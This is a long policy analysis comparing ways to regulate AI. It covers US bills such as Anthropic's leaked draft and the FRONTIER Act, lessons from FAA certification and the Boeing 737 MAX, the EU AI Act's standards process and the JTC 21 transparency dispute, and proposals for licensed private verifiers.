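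Tests for frontier AI are immature, so doubt will be common. Suppose a lab runs 300 tests of a safeguard and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If the pass mark is 1 in 100,000 and the lab has the burden of proof, it needs another 299,700 clean tests before it can release the model. If the government has the burden, it must show that the rate is too high, and 300 clean tests are not evidence of that.

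Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gives more detail, and would cover large companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It offers several ways to block a model and does not choose among them. Under one option, the agency could act only if a report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the model's risk. To stop labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

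### What the US government does now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It mainly checks whether the models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Biden administration started this work to match the AI safety institutes of other governments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to give access.

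On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Hassabis's proposal six weeks later used the same "up to 30 days". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the order gives no specifics about the tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Labs may decline to take part. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the order in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) but wanted Congress to make the protections mandatory.

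Later that month the government did stop a release, using the export-control order that froze Anthropic's strongest models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to the lack of any procedure. Export-control law, which exists to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, did not supply one. It sets no safety standard for AI models, so Anthropic had no test it could pass. The officials who could stop a model had no published test to apply, and CAISI, which did have tests, lacked the power to stop one.

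CAISI could close part of this gap without a new law by publishing common tests. In its critique of OpenAI's plan for federal AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the plan's risk evaluations and audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". If Congress sent auditors into labs next year, they would have no agreed standard to audit against. Common tests would also let buyers compare labs' results, which is hard while each lab designs its own tests.

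CAISI would have to keep its test questions secret, as Hassabis proposes for his body, so that labs could not train on them. NIST already does this with its face recognition tests. It publishes what it measures, how it scores and each product's error rates, but it keeps the test photographs secret and runs the developers' software on its own computers. In 2019 its results showed that many programs wrongly matched people from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. NIST had no power to ban those programs, so police forces could go on using them, but they could no longer say that nobody had measured the problem. Tests for biological weapons would need more secrecy, since even a description of the tasks could help an attacker.

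### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine the labs' models and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. These terms come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

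Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. A court deciding whether to block a model would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

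Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked to see the June framework as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he says that the draft leaves out some of what the company would like to see in law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz answers that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for bargaining.

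The critics have the stronger case overall, but Anthropic did not reverse itself on going to court first, which was already an option in its June framework. However, that framework also suggested that an agency might impose a temporary stop when danger was imminent, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. This would have addressed much of the complaint about delay. Anthropic clearly retreated on evaluators, since in June it wanted standards for them and was open to licensing, and the October draft has neither. Anthropic had asked for blocking powers "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay.

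### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23 with four colleagues. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade Trahan.

The two bills have much in common, despite the anger. Both use the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, both require an imminent risk before anyone can stop a model, and both override state laws on frontier safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that they differ mainly over who qualifies as an evaluator and who acts first.

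| | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers and self-certifies | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and court review available |
| Can the department update the rules? | It cannot set standards for evaluators or define a safe model | Yes, on licensing, safety frameworks and coverage |

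Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The Secretary can also restrict a model that a lab uses only internally, which matters because labs now have models they have not released.

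It seems right for the agency to act before a court rules when a danger is both catastrophic and imminent. A wrongful order costs a lab some weeks of sales, whereas waiting for a slow court case could leave a dangerous model in use until the case ends.

Neither bill makes a lab wait for approval, so both are less like the FAA than Amodei's comparison implies. The FRONTIER Act does have something like a pass mark. Licensed evaluators, called independent verification organisations, must judge whether a lab has reduced its risks enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weak because large expected benefits can justify a high chance of catastrophe. If a model's expected benefits were $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model could pass with just under a 10% chance of catastrophe.

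The lab would choose and pay the evaluator that makes this judgement. Only labs with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department could tighten the test by setting rules for what every lab's safety framework must contain. Without such rules, the public authority would leave the most important number to private judgement, even though its legitimacy was the justification for the scheme.

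LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A separate bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune may have a better chance of passing before 2027, according to Semafor. Cruz says it concerns catastrophic biological or nuclear risks.

### How aviation divides the work

The FAA enforces some standards written by outside bodies. RTCA, a private non-profit whose committees include manufacturers, airlines and officials, published DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the law. Manufacturers may propose another way, but few do.

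DO-178C grades software by what would happen if it failed. Software that could cause a crash is Level A and must satisfy 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D, where a failure would be minor. Someone other than the software's author must do the checking for 30 of the Level A objectives. More dangerous software also requires stronger evidence. Suppose a program decides whether to act by combining ten yes-or-no conditions. Testing every combination would take 1,024 (2¹⁰) tests. Level A requires proof that each condition can change the decision on its own, which takes as few as 11 tests.

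The regulators derived the pass mark for the whole aircraft from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a crash. They divided the risk equally among these, which allowed each failure to occur once in a billion hours.

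No manufacturer can confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The aviation software standard DO-178C therefore relies on records showing that engineers wrote down each requirement, traced it into the code and tested it, rather than assigning the software a failure rate.

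Aviation's division of labour is a good model for AI, but an AI agency would still have to invent the tests because the evidence does not transfer easily. Frontier AI has no accident record from which to derive a pass mark. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement such as "do not help anyone make a virus" to particular lines of code, because the model's behaviour comes from training.

### What delegation did at Boeing

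The FAA also delegates much of the checking. Boeing employees examine designs on the agency's behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the agency at first delegated about a third of the certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated nearly nine-tenths, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

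In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered new software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software worked as specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so its safety analysis rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Aviation rules forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, but they allow a single fault to cause a "major" one, so MCAS could rely on one sensor.

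Boeing later made the MCAS software about four times as powerful, and key certification engineers at the FAA did not know about the change. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing's documents never presented it as a complete function. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the agency's checking. A House committee found that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had perceived such pressure.

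The power to refuse did not help much either. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

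Anthropic's framework would avoid part of this problem, since its evaluators would not be the developer's employees. But the option that stops an agency from acting on its own view of the risk would have forced the FAA to make the same mistake. The warning about 15 crashes was the FAA's own assessment, so the agency would have had to wait until Boeing or an outside evaluator reached the same conclusion.

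After the crashes, Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. A 2020 law requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates work on critical safety features. An AI agency could adopt the same rule. For instance, it might let a private evaluator run thousands of tests, but only after examining the assumption that a lab's staff would notice an attack in time to stop it.

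### Expertise, speed and politics

CAISI's troubles suggest that an agency would find it difficult to hire people who understand frontier models, and the MAX shows what happens when a regulated company knows far more than its regulator. Money would help. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees and used them to hire reviewers, and its approval times fell by roughly half within a decade. Critics worry that the fees make the FDA too friendly to the industry, but a drug company cannot withhold its fee over a decision it dislikes. An AI agency would also need computing power and the right to inspect models, and Congress could provide both by law.

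Speed is the harder problem. The MAX took five years to certify even though it was a revision of an older aircraft, while labs release new models about every six months. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules. Verification becomes compulsory for the largest labs up to a year after the first suitable evaluator is licensed. It could therefore begin about 18 months after the law passed, or three generations of models later. The Secretary could issue emergency orders sooner, but would have little evidence to base them on without evaluators.

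Rules that an agency can update quickly also give its officials more discretion, and the export-control order showed labs how an administration might use that discretion. Hashim thinks this experience explains why Anthropic's draft limits the government so strictly. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency power. An administration that gave some other reason, such as competition with China, might still be able to use export controls.

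Political pressure can also keep the Secretary from blocking a dangerous model. The president can fire the Secretary, and may want a favoured company's model on the market. A lab can contest an order at a hearing and in court, but if the Secretary fails to issue one, the bill's main remedy is a report to Congress twice a year. Published tests would help in both cases. If CAISI announced the pass mark in advance and then published each model's score, the Secretary would have to explain in public why a model that passed was off the market, or why one that failed was still on it.

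## The case for recognised standards organisations, and what happened in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, legislators state what a high-risk AI system must achieve, and private standards organisations work out how a company can show that its system does so. This method dates from 1985. Until then, European governments had tried to write the technical details of products into law, and some of those laws took more than a decade to agree. The "New Approach" limited the law to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards.

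Toy safety shows how this can work. Under EU law, a toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on, and the standard EN 71 provides the test. If a part comes off the toy and fits entirely inside a small cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat, the toy fails. Legislators never had to debate the cylinder's dimensions, and a manufacturer can run the test in seconds.

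*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act takes its method from product safety, unlike earlier EU laws on digital technology such as the data protection law GDPR.

### Why leave the detail to a committee

Few people know how to test an AI system well, and no government could hire most of them. They can serve on a standards committee for a few days a month while keeping their jobs at companies, universities and laboratories. Rival companies on a committee also keep a check on one another, because if one proposes a test that suits its own product, its competitors have good reason to object. Aviation has relied on such committees for decades.

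A committee can also admit people whom an industry body might leave out. Consumer groups, trade unions and small firms take part in drafting European standards, and anyone may comment on a finished draft. The committees work by consensus, meaning that no important group maintains a serious objection, though some members may still disagree. Aidan Gomez's complaint that the large American labs decide who takes part would be harder to make against such a process.

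The third advantage is that the law can stay the same while the technology changes. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and those words could stay in force for decades while the committee replaces the tests. A company with a better method can use it without waiting for the committee, since following the standard is optional.

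These arguments are strong for questions of measurement, such as how to choose test cases for a dosing tool or how to check that a result is repeatable, but much weaker for setting the pass mark. An engineer can measure how often a program wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud, but has no special authority to decide how many wrongful accusations are acceptable. Teresa Anjinho, who as European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised the same concern in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, writing that the standards organisations would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

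### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Parliament and the member states put a general requirement into law.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations to write a standard for it. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.
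3. A technical committee writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The national bodies appoint its experts.
4. The draft goes out for a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote.
5. After revising the draft, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
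7. Companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity with the law.

The European Commission described its role in a reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but they neither write the text nor vote on it. For the final assessment, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard's requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Parliament or a member state can still object after a standard is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

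The Commission's check matters because the presumption is hard to overturn. Suppose a cited standard allowed a dosing tool to pass even if one in 100 of its doses was dangerous. A regulator who thought this was too many would have to challenge the standard or show that the tool broke the law despite meeting it. In the meantime, the company could keep selling the tool.

EU judges have therefore treated these private documents as something close to legislation. In James Elliott Construction (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards on request. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but not for drafts or minutes. So citizens can ask the Commission for a copy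 of the first AI standard instead of buying it from a shop such as iTeh Standards (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on May 22, 2023, asking for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. The experts therefore spent more than a year writing standards for a law that could still change. The Commission replaced the request with an amended one in 2025.

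In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

JTC 21 also could not save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the leading international standard on AI management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because its idea of risk differs from the AI Act's. Such a standard mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. For example, a lender could manage the risks to its business well and still wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people.

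The standards were due in August 2025 but were not ready. In October CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including having a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts. The measures also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. So if a consumer group noticed that a test left out children, but the national bodies approved the draft anyway, the published standard could still contain the gap.

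The first standard to finish, EN 18286, does not seem to have used the shortcut, since iTeh Standards lists a formal vote that closed on June 11, 2026. Its dates also suggest that votes were not the main cause of delay. About 29 months passed between the Commission's request and the start of the public enquiry, while the enquiry, revision and vote together took less than nine. Skipping the vote could have saved only part of those nine months and would have left known problems in the text.

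Meanwhile, the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a Commission proposal from November 2025 to delay them until standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. The delay would have helped companies that wanted to comply, but it could also have let companies on the committee postpone their own duties by working slowly.

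The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits, a delay of 16 months. The duties apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, a year later than planned. The dosing tool would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

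A draft of the law from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. It also mentions delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on, so the original dates might have slipped even if the standards had been ready on time.

### The Commission's fallback

The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" without the committee if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline or produce standards that don't adequately protect fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity.

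The Commission missed its chance to use this power as a threat. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was worried about the delays but had no plans to write common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October 2026 it proposed changes to speed up standard-setting and clarify when it may use common specifications.

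Clearer rules on when the Commission can take over would help, since a committee has more reason to hurry if someone else could do its work. But the Commission would need experts to write a good specification for, say, the accuracy of a hiring tool, and many of the best candidates already sit on JTC 21. If the Commission took over too readily, these experts' employers might stop lending them to the committee and lobby the Commission instead.

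### One finished standard

As of early December 2026, EN 18286 is the only AI standard that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12 and the Commission cited it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took nearly 41 months from request to citation, or six to seven generations of frontier models.

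JTC 21 has finished other documents, but they do not have this legal effect. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published standards and 35 under development. The published ones include reports on data quality and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, meaning the procedures and records by which a company controls how it develops and maintains its AI. The maker of the dosing tool would need a procedure for testing the tool, a record of the results and a person responsible for acting on them. But because the standard applies to every sector, including hiring software as well as medicine, it cannot define a dangerous dose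 or set a limit on how many such doses are too many.

Checking a company's procedures is still useful, because good procedures can prevent mistakes like Boeing's failure to tell key FAA engineers about changes to the 737 MAX's software. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting and helped to write EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures, but the company could follow all of them and still sell a bad tool.

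The drafts that deal more directly with AI systems are still unfinished. They include one on risk management and a two-part framework on trustworthiness, which covers human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Small companies in particular need these standards, because writing their own proof of compliance takes lawyers and engineers they may not have. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and called harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

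### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, published a count of JTC 21's members. Of the 143 it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. No public list gives the members' employers, so the group worked them out itself, and the count omits anyone it could not identify.

The Commission disagrees. It told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Its figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform that the public can't access.

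Both counts could be roughly right. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, 64 or 65 of the 143 members worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If just eight consultants had ticked "independent" on the questionnaire, that would have been enough to reverse the majority. A consultant may be independent or may have a large AI company as a client, and neither count shows which, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

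A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay an employee to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may send someone to a few. The EU tries to even this out with grants to four organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The grants average about €4.2 million a year in total and must cover all the organisations' standards work, from toys to machinery. The Commission concedes that long procedures and the cost of attending still make it hard for them to contribute.

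Even so, they have more influence than the Observatory's figures imply. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But only national standards bodies have formal votes, so a consumer group that loses an argument in the committee has to persuade them country by country.

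### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and Anjinho opened an inquiry on September 26. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, give access to minutes and working documents, and balance the interests represented on the committee. The group proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws.

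The Commission had earlier said it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the court rulings. In its formal reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the result, but insisted that the standards organisations are responsible for the technical content. It also said it did not know the experts' affiliations. The internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct for meetings limits what members can reveal about who said what.

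The Commission rejected the expert-group rules mainly because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that requirement would exclude the companies that build AI and know most about it. This is a good reason to let people with interests take part, but not to keep their interests secret. The Commission's own expert groups admit companies as members, who are listed in a public register, and JTC 21 could do the same without excluding any experts.

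The Commission also argues that free access to the drafts might cut sales of standards, which earn money for CEN and CENELEC's national members. That may justify charging for drafts, but a list of committee members' employers would not compete with anything the national members sell.

In April 2026 Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it supervised the work, but said important questions about transparency remained. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards, but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally demand more openness.

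The European Ombudsman's decision, dated November 25, found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

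The decision clears the Commission but does not settle the dispute over the committee. The Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. She therefore judged only whether the Commission had supervised them properly, and it could have done so even if industry dominated the drafting. Her suggestions are not binding.

### Engineers, lawyers and the documents companies write

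In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone argues that the divide between engineering and law is a deeper problem than a slow committee. AI standards need engineers, who ask how a system fails and how to test it, and lawyers, who ask who is responsible and how a person can challenge a decision. Few people know both fields well, and the two groups lack shared terms for questions that involve both.

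The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system (Article 14) and that the system be accurate (Article 15), but these requirements can conflict. A dosing model that combines hundreds of measurements might be more accurate than a simple formula, but a doctor could not follow its reasoning well enough to notice a bad recommendation. The Act left it to the standards to specify how much accuracy a company should give up for better oversight.

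People can disagree about what even a word like "error" means. Suppose 100,000 families claim a benefit and 1,000 of them are committing fraud. A program flags 90% of the fraudulent families and 5% of the honest ones, or 900 fraudulent families and 4,950 honest ones. An engineer can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 5%. A lawyer for an accused family will ask how likely it is that a flagged family is honest, which is about 85%. Under a standard that allowed "an error rate of 5%", the program would pass if that meant the share of honest families who are flagged, but fail if it meant the share of flagged families who are honest.

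Cofone argues that providers will settle such questions themselves if no standard does. A provider has to document how its system meets the law, so it chooses the measure and the pass mark. When someone is harmed and sues, the court may have little else to judge the system by. The provider's document then becomes the working standard, and the people affected may never learn who wrote it.

He concedes that courts or regulators may reject what a provider wrote. This weakens his conclusion somewhat, since a judge can appoint an expert or compare the system with a competitor's. But most people who are wrongly refused a job or a benefit never reach court.

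### The Dutch benefits scandal

Cofone's main example of the harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to select claims for fraud checks. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In Cofone's view, no published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction before the harm had spread.

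A standard would probably have helped. If one had required the agency to check a random sample of flagged families every few months and publish how many had done nothing wrong, officials and journalists could have spotted the problem years earlier.

But many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, not through the algorithm's risk score. Officials demanded repayment of a whole year's allowance over small mistakes such as an unpaid contribution, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Even a perfect standard for the algorithm would have left this repayment rule in place. The Dutch data protection authority also found that the tax authority's use of nationality data had broken existing law.

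### Is delay or delegation at fault?

The Dutch case shows what can happen when an agency checks its own system against its own criteria. That supports outside standards, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should write them. The case is not evidence that late standards do harm, because the tax authority was using its algorithm years before the Commission requested any standards.

Cofone's other cases suggest that giving the job to a government does not solve the problem. In the United States, federal agencies wrote detailed guidelines on fair hiring tests in 1978 but have not produced an equivalent for AI. Canada's proposed AI law left key definitions for a ministry to write later, and critics objected that they could not judge a law whose real content did not exist yet. This criticism helped to slow the bill, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so Cofone's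 claim that the criticism killed it is too simple.

So delegation can work, and private committees are not the only bodies that run late. The toy standard works because the law and the test concern the same thing, a child choking on a small part, and nearly everyone agrees that this should not happen. The AI Act gave JTC 21 phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" without saying appropriate for whom, or how much human oversight could be given up to achieve it, so the experts had to make political choices before they could write technical tests. This probably explains some of the delay, along with the early start and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, though nobody has measured how much.

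Cofone proposes that lawyers and engineers draft legal provisions together from the start, so that standards bodies receive clearer instructions. He admits that this would not give those bodies more staff or stop companies from preferring loose specifications. A more direct remedy would be for the Commission to settle the political choices in its request. It could, for example, require a benefits agency to limit the share of accused families who are innocent, and specify that limit. JTC 21 would then work out how to measure the share.

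The Omnibus has allowed more time to finish the standards. If those on accuracy and oversight are still missing in December 2027, a company selling a fraud-screening program will have to certify it against its own criteria, unless the Commission has written common specifications by then.

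## The case for licensed private verifiers that compete

The EU's standards committee had to agree on one text before any company could rely on it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark propose that governments instead let several private organisations try different ways of checking AI at the same time. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

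They argue that governments have the authority to set an acceptable level of risk but struggle to turn it into technical tests, while AI companies have the skill but not the authority. Hadfield and Clark therefore divide the work:

1. The government states the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a general principle.
2. It licenses private organisations that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
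3. Companies that build or use AI must hire one of these organisations, but they can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps auditing the licence holders, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fall short.

In one example, about biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not get useful help from the model. The experts would define high confidence and make the requirement more specific as they learned more.

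### Why competition might find better tests

Suppose each new way of testing hiring software for discrimination has a 30% chance of working well. A committee that picks one method without trying it has a 30% chance of success. If five verifiers each try a different method, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This comparison overstates the advantage of competition because a committee can test methods before it chooses one, though a committee has little reason to test five quickly.

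Competition could also attract private investment. Hadfield and Clark think that governments are bad at taking the financial risks that new technology requires, whereas investors could back several verifiers and expect some to fail. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI agents may let small teams do far more supervisory work, and that competing private bodies would discover how best to use them. The government might also have to oversee only five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies, and each verifier would have a reason to report rivals that cheat.

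Verifiers can compete only if they have enough customers, and Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies building a particular kind of AI cannot support several verifiers. Frontier AI has nearly that few developers, so the scheme looks better suited to products with many makers, such as hiring software or medical tools.

Companies that can choose their verifier may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that verifiers would compete only on cost and efficiency, because any that failed to achieve the outcome the government required would lose its licence. That should work for self-driving cars, since the government can count accidents, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the models that a strict verifier approves have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those that a lenient verifier approves have a 3% chance. After ten years, there is a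 74% chance that the lenient verifier's models have caused no catastrophe, compared with 90% for the strict one's. So the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which is the technical work it hoped to delegate.

### What the American states have passed

An early version of California's SB 813 was more generous to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by an AI product if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the product. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised it as a predictable framework that would not stifle innovation. But immunity would have made a certificate extremely valuable, giving developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

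SB 813, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, grants no legal immunity. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, which leaves room for competition. But no company has to hire a designated organisation, and in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

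Four other states have acted or have a bill pending. The table compares their measures with the main parts of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The details come from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

| State | Status in late 2026 | Does the state set the outcome? | Does it license verifiers? | Must developers hire one? |
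|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 813) | Law since September | No | Yes, once it has criteria | No |
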